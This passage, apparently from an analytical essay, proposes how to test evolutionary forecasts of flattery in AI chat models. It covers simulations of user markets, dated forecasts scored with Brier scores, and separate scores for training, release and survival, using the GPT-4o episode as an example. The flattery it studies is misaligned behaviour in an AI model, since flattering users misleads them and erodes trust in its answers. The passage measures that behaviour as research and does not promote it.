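The simulation leaves out much that matters for behaviours such as flattery. Its users always know whether an answer was correct, and they don't influence one another. Kim and colleagues suggest adding cost, delay and trust, but someone would have to estimate how much real users care about each. They also propose validating such a market by comparing its ranking of models with a public ranking by downloads or market share, or by making one model slower and checking that its users leave. A forecast about flattery could be checked in a similar way, by testing whether the simulation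 reproduces the results of a real trial that its designers hadn't seen.

### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test needs a behaviour that outsiders can measure in the same way before and after a new round of releases. Conlon and Schwardmann's 60 messages could be used to measure flattery. The forecasters would first measure payoffs, from records of switching or randomised trials, and then publish a dated forecast that states the selection route, the expected change and the probability they assign to it.

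"No change" would be the hardest simple forecast to beat, because flattery has shown no clear trend. An evolutionary forecast has the best chance of beating it when payoffs change. For example, if some companies give users' ratings more weight in training and others don't, the evolutionary forecast might be that flattery will increase more in the first group's next models than in the second's. The "no change" forecast would be that there will be no difference between the groups. A forecast based on developers' stated intent would be that flattery will decline wherever a company has promised a decline. A panel of experts could provide a further comparison.

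The test would also need many releases. Suppose the forecasters assign an 80% probability to an increase in flattery in each of ten new models, and it increases in seven. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an increase, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The forecasters would score 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time. If increases and decreases were equally likely, there would still be a 17% chance of seven or more increases in ten releases. Rivals also copy one another, so ten releases may amount to fewer than ten independent results.

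Models change quickly enough that a test could cover more than one generation within a year or two. For example, GPT-5.1 came out after the protests of August 2025 and had a retirement date of 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The GPT-4o case suggests scoring three forecasts separately: what training will produce, what the company will release and what will stay in use. A forecaster could have been right about the April update's training and launch but wrong about its survival, and a single score would hide this. Separate scores would also prevent forecasters from ignoring models that are never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026.

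If a forecast failed, the published inputs would help researchers find out why. They could measure the payoffs again after the releases and rerun the same model with the new values. If the corrected forecast matched what happened, the original payoffs were probably wrong. If it still failed, the cause was more likely the copying rule, the list of types or a developer's decision that the model had left out.
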